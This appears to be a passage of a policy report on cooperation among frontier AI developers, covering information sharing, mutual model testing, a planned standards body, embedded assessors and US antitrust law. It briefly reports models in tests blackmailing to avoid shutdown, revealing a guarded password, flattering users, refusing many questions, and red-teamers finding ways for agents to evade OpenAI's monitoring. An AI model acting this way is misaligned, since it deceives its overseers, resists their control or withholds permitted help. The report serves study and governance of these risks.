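Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI, which a group of academics has run since 2019. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experiences of people who had run 43 games over four years. Teams often broke their agreements, and no team delayed deploying an AI system because of safety concerns.

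These games are best treated as a record of how people between 2020 and 2024 imagined an AI race. They took place before AI models broke into real companies during tests, and before the White House accord of September 2026. They also had no control group, so the facilitators' impressions could reflect the rules they had written or the kind of person who enjoys such games. Players faced no real consequences if they ended the world. The games are more useful for suggesting how an agreement might break down than for estimating how often one would.

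*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, comes closer to measuring the temptation to skimp on safety. It found that the pressure to do so comes from falling behind in the race. If real labs respond the same way, a losing lab is the most likely to abandon a safety agreement, and the leader's goodwill won't be enough to preserve it.

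### From students to companies

Experimenters cannot threaten participants with ruin. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. A disaster in their game only reduced the money students had been given. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they also raise the reward for free riding, so it isn't clear that the results would improve.

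Students are a narrow sample too. The results from the 16 cities show that the effects of the same rules can depend heavily on who is playing, even when all the players are middle-class undergraduates of about the same age. If Fehr and Gächter's successors had worked only in Boston and Zurich, punishment would look far more reliable than it is.

Companies also differ from individuals. A firm can hire analysts to work out its best strategy, may be less willing than an angry student to spend money on punishing a rival for no return, and has managers who answer to shareholders. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, tried to capture something like this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. In the version where countries elected someone to play for them, selfish players were more likely to win the elections. They paid less than their share,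 and fairer players made up nearly all of the difference. The groups could still reach their target because money from one player can replace money from another. In a weakest-link task, such as a common pause, the fairer players could not have covered for the selfish ones.

These experiments may be most artificial in how much the players can see. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a computer reported every contribution accurately and at no cost. By contrast, Rijnland had to send inspectors with a measuring rod, and the NRC learned only in 1987 that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty. An AI developer's real safety effort is much harder to measure than a dike, so developers who punished one another would probably miss more offenders, and punish more innocent parties, than the students did.

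## What AI developers have done together so far

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had shared threat information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Two of them had tested each other's models and given outside assessors access to their internal work. Three had discussed a common standards body, SAFA, but do not seem to have launched it. Several of their leaders had called for slower development, but the companies had not agreed to slow down.

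### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Those six were still its only listed members in May 2026. Neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer was on the list.

In October 2023 the FMF's founders and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. By comparison, drug and vaccine companies owe WHO about $28 million every year under the influenza Framework. The FMF doesn't disclose its budget or what each member pays in its 2026 publications on information sharing.

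Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first shared work they were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards), the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies, and it did the same with OpenAI's threat reports. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what else the companies could safely share.

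All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

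Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks, designing tests or planning for incidents. A company that learns of a rival's dangerous new capability is therefore not supposed to use that information to develop the same capability. The FMF has not explained how it would detect a breach or respond to one.

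In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures in the agreement's first year. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" requests, which could come from a legitimate scientist or somebody planning an attack. The FMF hoped to bring in other frontier developers next.

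Outsiders can verify very little of this. The FMF has not published how many warnings members sent, who sent them, or which incidents the warnings helped prevent. It could have published the same progress report whether one of the six members sent 95 out of 100 warnings or all six contributed equally. Varian's theory predicts something like the first case, with the most motivated party contributing most of the effort. The books at Castellón recorded individual fines, so Ostrom could estimate how often farmers stole water. The FMF could publish yearly totals without revealing any vulnerabilities.

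### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's next publication, the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), covers how to organise such exchanges and distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange, mostly to prevent future harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is urgent work to contain the damage and recover from it.

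If a lab's model escaped from a test, for example, shutting it down would be incident response. Notifying a government agency would be incident reporting, and explaining to rival labs how the model got out would be information sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) recommends that the reporting of near misses stay voluntary. It argues that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem also obliges them to report it to a regulator, and that vague reporting rules would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. The history of epidemic reporting and the American scheme for pilots to report errors to NASA both support the first argument.

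But the FMF's own members would have to file the reports, so they gain from narrow reporting rules whether or not those rules make anyone safer. The pilots' scheme also had the backing of a regulator that could ground an airline. If AI companies share near misses only with one another, the government may never learn of them.

The brief was published in the same month as Gemini's break-ins, before Anthropic had noticed Claude's. Google and Anthropic both belonged to the FMF, but its agreement could not have helped until somebody spotted the fault at their shared contractor. Even then, it isn't clear that a contractor's badly configured test environment would have counted as a flaw in a model, an attack on one or a dangerous capability.

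### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to customers, and OpenAI used Claude through its public API. Each company switched off some external safeguards on its own models so that they wouldn't interrupt the tests.

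OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August, the same day as Anthropic. Its tests fell into four groups.

| OpenAI's test | The question it addressed | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model keep to its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them? | About as well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
| Jailbreaking | Can a user talk the model out of its safeguards? | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
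| Hallucination | Does the model make up facts when it can't look them up? | They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more things up |
| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or work against them? | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3, the best of OpenAI's models, but Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

In one of the instruction tests, the model received a secret password and a user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the easier version. But in one case, Opus 4 revealed the password even after identifying the user's request as a typical attack and working out that it should return an empty reply.

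Anthropic was more interested in what models might do if they had a chance to cause harm. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic used Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each model. An automated investigator also examined every model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns, and researchers built fictional scenarios by hand. In some scenarios, a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

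Every model tried blackmail at least sometimes when given a clear opportunity and a strong motive. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the others to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after only a direct request. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found every model except o3 too ready to flatter or agree with its users. Anthropic concluded that none of the models was severely misaligned.

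Comparisons between the two companies' models need caution. In another of the instruction tests, where users tried to coax the model into breaking its developer's rules, OpenAI reused attacks that people had devised against its own models. This may have made Claude look more robust than it was. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score many of the results, and its testing software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. These problems mostly favour Claude, so o3's good results in Anthropic's tests are probably more reliable than Claude's good results against the reused attacks.

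The exercise gave each company new ways to test its models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as arguing that no single team can think of every useful scenario, and OpenAI valued the unusual scenarios, such as a test of when models report wrongdoing by their users' organisations. It is less clear whether the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems the company was already working on, and it had launched GPT-5, with improvements in several of these areas, before the results came out.

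A more serious limitation is that the companies tested only models they had already released, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out. A rival's warning would therefore come after the public was using the model, and would never come for a model that stays inside the company. An exchange on the 2025 terms would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

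OpenAI hoped for further rounds and suggested that common testing software would make them easier, but it isn't clear that the two companies have held one. Earlier in August 2025, according to Engadget, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The two companies still published their results together a few weeks later.

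### Warnings about Chinese copying

In April 2026, American developers were sharing information about Chinese firms' attempts to copy their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a company sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copier gets some of the original's abilities without paying for the research behind them.

There is a reasonable safety argument for labs to work together against model copying. A copy may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A lab can close suspicious accounts, but the people behind them can then open accounts with a rival, so warning the other labs gives more protection than acting alone. Copying also fits the FMF's category of threats fairly well.

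However, distillation also lets competitors offer similar products for less, so the labs would have good reason to do the same thing even if it were safe. Anthropic's quarrel with OpenAI was about the same commercial interest, and nobody suggested that OpenAI would build a model without safeguards. Lawmakers have also mixed commercial and safety concerns. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a Senate proposal on antitrust that would cover information about Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, loss of control, and biological threats.

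The warnings would probably look the same whichever motive was stronger. A more revealing test would be whether the labs are as quick to share embarrassing information that protects the public but brings them no sales, such as their own containment failures. In 2026 they mostly disclosed such failures publicly and after the event, and Anthropic, Meta and Google did so only after OpenAI's case had put everyone on alert.

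Cooperation against copying could also lengthen the American labs' lead. Askell and colleagues argued that close competition makes cooperation harder, so a longer lead might give the labs more room to slow down, but they could equally use that room to earn more money. Any lasting pause would need Chinese developers to take part, and they would have less reason to trust a safety agreement designed by companies that had just joined forces against them.

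The labs' cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that they would defend the public together. Each lab loses directly when someone copies its model, so b, the harm a party expects to suffer itself, is already high. Responsible Care likewise seems to have done more about accidents than pollution.

### How the three largest labs came to plan SAFA

The plan for SAFA began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and expected the industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

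Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. 李 describes both events in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site that draws on reporting by the American technology outlet The Information.

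On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, so that researchers could understand the dangers better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all supported him. Amodei also wanted AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before his essay appeared.

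OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the talks had been going on for several weeks. He also said the companies could coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver.

Reactions were divided. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies setting them. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax, and Huang called them irresponsible. But 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight on 22 September, and the next day Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

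Altman's promise bound only OpenAI, and in Gan's model rivals only partly follow a lab that slows down alone. The leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay could all sincerely prefer a slower race but keep racing if none trusted the others to stop. Their public support may have led them to trust one another somewhat more, but the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also announced ambitious targets that they later missed.

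### What SAFA would do

By 24 September the three companies were considering who should lead the new body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December.

Its planned work has four parts:

- It would support testing by outside organisations before a company releases a model.
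- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would accredit independent auditors.

The companies had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, but some of SAFA's planners doubted that it had enough resources. They wanted to add to CAISI's tests but had not settled how to divide the work.

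Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The planners considered Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, for scientific adviser. They had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Well-known names might make SAFA more credible, but INPO's credibility depended more on its inspectors and on the regulator that backed them.

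Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to face evaluation at first. SAFA might include them later if their models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA itself would set. This exclusion could matter a great deal because a common standard is a weakest-link good, meaning it is only as strong as its weakest contributor. Some in the industry fear instead that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

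The reported plans also leave out enforcement. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what powers SAFA would have. FINRA's threat of expulsion works because federal law makes membership compulsory. Unless Congress passes a similar law, a lab could leave SAFA after a bad evaluation and keep selling the same models. It isn't clear how SAFA could bind a company that never joined.

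One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that founding another organisation might not solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worries. That concern is fair, since SAFA so far consists of a name, a list of functions and some candidates. But it's too early to treat SAFA as a failure. The Dutch often spent years negotiating their dike reforms, and some of the agreements lasted for centuries.

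OpenAI also supports Appia, another new standards project, which aims to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that this would make it easier to reuse evidence when different organisations supply the models, computing infrastructure and applications. Like SAFA, Appia would still need someone to apply the criteria and someone to act on the results.

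### Outside assessors inside the labs

Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, an outside assessor, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, including the pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), but this access goes much further than reviewing a document the company has written.

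OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How far it extends | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each organisation |
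| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

A developer's right to redact can make an outside assessment hard to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a serious safety reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have removed the same evidence.

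Inspection has also found weaknesses that a company might not have disclosed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

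This is much closer to a dike inspection than anything the FMF has described, because outsiders did the inspecting. It also avoids a problem in the 2025 exercise, since assessors with internal access can examine a model before its release. But the AI assessors work by agreement with the company they assess, and their main sanction is publication. Rijnland's inspectors did not need the landholder's permission, and they could have the repairs done and charge him double.

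The agreements are also between each lab and its assessors, so they create no obligations between the labs. METR's presence in both companies may partly make up for that, because an assessor who works with several labs is more likely to notice a weakness they share, such as the faulty test environment that went undetected for months in 2026. It isn't clear whether METR's agreements would let it warn one lab about something it learned inside the other.

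## Legal record: what competition law allows AI developers to do together

Public law gave Dutch water boards the power to fine a landholder and eventually take his farm, but SAFA's planners have no such power. If three AI companies wrote the boards' rules into a private contract and agreed to punish whoever broke them, a court might find the contract illegal.

### Why a water board may do what competitors may not

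American competition law, or antitrust law, applies mainly to private agreements. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell. The Supreme Court upheld the programme because the state had imposed it, although the same limit would probably have been illegal if the growers had agreed on it themselves.

However, the government has to be in charge in practice. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told cheaper businesses to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Court denied the board the state's immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. Rijnland's landowners might have failed that test, since they named their own successors. The SEC supervises FINRA, but SAFA would have no equivalent supervisor unless Congress created one.

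What the members agree to do also matters. Landholders who shared the work on a dike still competed to sell their grain, but an agreement to grow less grain would have raised its price. Sharing threat information is more like the dike work, while a pause in AI development is more like agreeing to grow less grain, because the companies would be holding back what they sell.

### Conduct banned outright and conduct weighed for its effects

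Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab may slow down on its own. Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Others fall under the rule of reason, under which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If two bakeries agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day each, the agreement is illegal per se, even if they have a sensible reason for the limit. If they agree to share a delivery van instead, a court would ask whether the arrangement does customers more good than harm.

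Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output, like price-fixing, are illegal per se. He quotes a 1984 Supreme Court decision about college football, in which the Court made an exception and applied the rule of reason because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules. It still struck down their limit on televised games. AI labs would find it hard to claim the same exception, since they can build models without agreeing to pause.

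A company convicted of a crime under section 1 can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors mostly save criminal charges for plain cartels, so a published safety agreement would be more likely to lead to a civil suit. But private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for six months, they would lose $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

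### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is bad for the public. Labs could still defend a shared safety test by showing that it produces better models or gives buyers useful information. They could not defend a pause by arguing that racing is too dangerous, although that is the main reason for a pause.

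Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the labs would have to convince a court that the scale of the danger justifies a different rule. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

### The European test

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its treaty, bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

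- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

European competition law leaves more room for public benefits than American law does. About 25 years ago, the makers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines agreed to stop producing the least energy-efficient ones. The European Commission allowed the agreement, and counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills.

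The EU has an exemption from its competition rules for joint research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the exemption's reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. A pause by all the leading labs would be harder to justify, because it might leave little competition at the frontier. The labs sell their models in Europe, so EU law would still apply even if they had an American exemption.

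### Four kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

| Cooperation | Legal risk in the United States | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Exchanging prices or release plans, or agreeing to refuse a customer |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Learning what a rival will launch and when |
| Setting common standards | Moderate | Letting a few companies write rules that exclude others |
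| Agreeing to slow development | High | Making the commitment binding |

Even the safest kind of cooperation makes company lawyers nervous. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that its members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Companies can fairly easily defend exchanging warnings, but jointly deciding to block a customer could look like a boycott.

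Testing unreleased models is more useful but riskier. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. The companies could reduce the risk by giving the work to an outside assessor who reports dangers but not launch plans.

Standards can improve safety, but an industry can also use them against a competitor. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the piping that protects wires in buildings, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a widely used fire-safety code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost 394 to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the manufacturer's multimillion-dollar award.

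The legal risk of a pause depends a good deal on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a danger test and notifies its rivals, who then stop work on similar models. Felstead compares three versions. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low. A formal agreement to stop could be illegal per se. If each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still limit what another lab can sell.

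Written commitments and records of labs checking on one another would help make a pause work, but a plaintiff could also use them in court as evidence of an agreement. Asking labs to pause without an agreement among them is legally safe but has a poor record. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no lab did.

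### The existing legal routes

A company that is unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is too slow when a new attack is spreading but acceptable for a standards body that took as long to plan. Neither prevents a customer or a state government from suing.

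The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection to research joint ventures. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Shared tests could qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also suits formal ventures better than informal exchanges, such as a quick call between two engineers who have noticed the same flaw.

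A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. SAFA might not qualify if three companies write its standards and everyone else learns of them afterwards.

Cybersecurity offers the closest precedent. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained cautious, and twenty months later Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing. According to Just Security, the law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the rules much clearer. The exemption could cover sharing information about an attempt to steal a model, but probably not about a model that deceives its operators.

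DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps that law's protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035.

Companies also have less general guidance than they used to. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and do not seem to have replaced them yet. They began an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that asked for specific advice on AI safety. The old guidelines would have given the biggest labs limited help, because their main "safety zone" covered only groups with a combined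 share of no more than 20% of a market.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go beyond the cybersecurity law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an antitrust exemption for work on six kinds of danger:

- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
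- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of the ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that could cause any of these
- unauthorised access to models

Companies could exchange information and assistance about these dangers. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice. They would not have to wait for its approval, and the notice would stay secret.

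*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement lists support from Google and a range of think tanks and industry groups, but does not mention agreed delays, the most far-reaching part of the bill. It also states that the bill prohibits price-fixing and boycotts, though in the bill's text those prohibitions apply only to information sharing.

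Companies could still be sued over an agreed delay, but they would have a better chance of winning. A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the dangers overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar provision in June as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). His version would give the government more control by requiring companies to notify the FTC as well, and by removing their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith.

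It is unclear whether the final text of the annual defence bill will include the antitrust exemption proposed in the Senate. In mid-September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said the proposal was now part of the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured an exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but did not describe it as settled. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Congress was still working on it in early December.

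### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California on 18 September. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) describes the suit as a proposed class action, meaning the four want to represent other subscribers too. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made the users' subscriptions less valuable.

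The users built their complaint on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs can argue that both men knew the legal risk and went ahead.

The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Several executives who praised the same essay could simply have the same opinion. Altman's remark could also mean OpenAI would slow down alone, which is legal. The subscribers also cannot collect damages unless they lost something, so they would need to show that models arrived later or worked worse than they otherwise would have.

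The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The law protects such requests, even when competitors make them together. No rulings appear to have been reported by early December. The plaintiffs filed six days after Amodei's essay, which shows how quickly talk of a slowdown can bring a lawsuit.

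Lehane's statement that OpenAI needs no waiver for safety work and Amodei's apparently opposite view may both be right. Amodei was writing about the pace of development, whereas SAFA's planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors mostly carries low or moderate legal risk. The difficult case would be a SAFA rule that no member may release a model until it passes a test, because such a rule is both a safety standard and a limit on output.

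### Does the law need to change?

Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law discourages useful safety work, including work that a court would probably allow. He does not want a general exemption, since the AI industry is already concentrated. Congress could instead amend the research law to permit temporary limits on output when a specific danger appears, or copy the cybersecurity exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop at defined danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

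It is hard to know how much safety work the law prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the harm lies mostly in projects that companies never start, which leave no record. A Just Security article reports that lab employees often privately blame their lawyers' antitrust worries. But those worries also give a company a convenient excuse if it doesn't want to help a rival. The article also comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind the Banks and Schiff bill. The FMF's members have shared threat information since 2025 without an antitrust exemption.

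The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, asked a panel of experts for its *AI & Antitrust* feature of 17 November how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI. Six of the seven answers it quotes reject an antitrust exemption, though several of those six welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that even weighing safety against competition might conflict with the Professional Engineers decision. The Chamber selected this small group, so the answers cannot show what antitrust experts in general believe.

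Guidance would probably be enough to reassure companies about sharing information on threats or testing models. It would reassure them less about the slowdown the Chamber asked about, because government agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop subscribers from suing.

A broader objection is that the leading labs would use joint safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. The Trump administration has accused them of "moat-digging", or building barriers to competition, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint when he called them a cartel. The charge has some force because compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit costs $5 million, a lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 50%. Applying the rules only above a capability threshold would exempt most small companies, but they would still have reason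 to worry about who sets the threshold.

The charge applies less well to a pause, because if only the leading labs stop, smaller rivals get time to catch up. An exemption could also help smaller developers share warnings, since none of them belongs to the FMF and few can afford long legal reviews. The administration supports some cooperation between the labs. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, and in the summer the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves.

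## Comparison: which institutional features could transfer to AI safety work

AI developers would still have to decide what kind of institution to build even if Congress let them cooperate on everything. Eight features recur in the arrangements that lasted, and each depended on a condition that the developers may not meet.

| Feature | AI counterpart | Condition that made it work | Do the labs meet it? |
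|---|---|---|---|
| Defined membership | Every developer above a capability threshold | The rules covered everyone who could let the water in | No |
| Contributions in proportion to benefit | Dues based on revenue or computing power | Members could measure the shares and got something for them | Partly |
| Scheduled inspection | Outside assessors at set points in a model's development | Inspectors needed no invitation and could measure what mattered | Partly |
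| Graduated sanctions | Penalties rising from a warning to a ban on release | Somebody could collect them | No |
| Repair at the defaulter's expense | An outside team runs the skipped tests and bills the lab | Outsiders could do the work, and the debtor had land to seize | For tests, but rarely for models |
| Cheap dispute settlement | A standing panel of technical experts | Judges knew the canal, and the facts were easy to see | They could, but have no panel |
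| Protection for honest reporters | Confidential reports and lighter penalties | Reporting cost little or brought help | Barely |
| Backstop authority | A regulator that can halt a release | The state was willing to step in | Not at the US federal level |

### Membership and contributions

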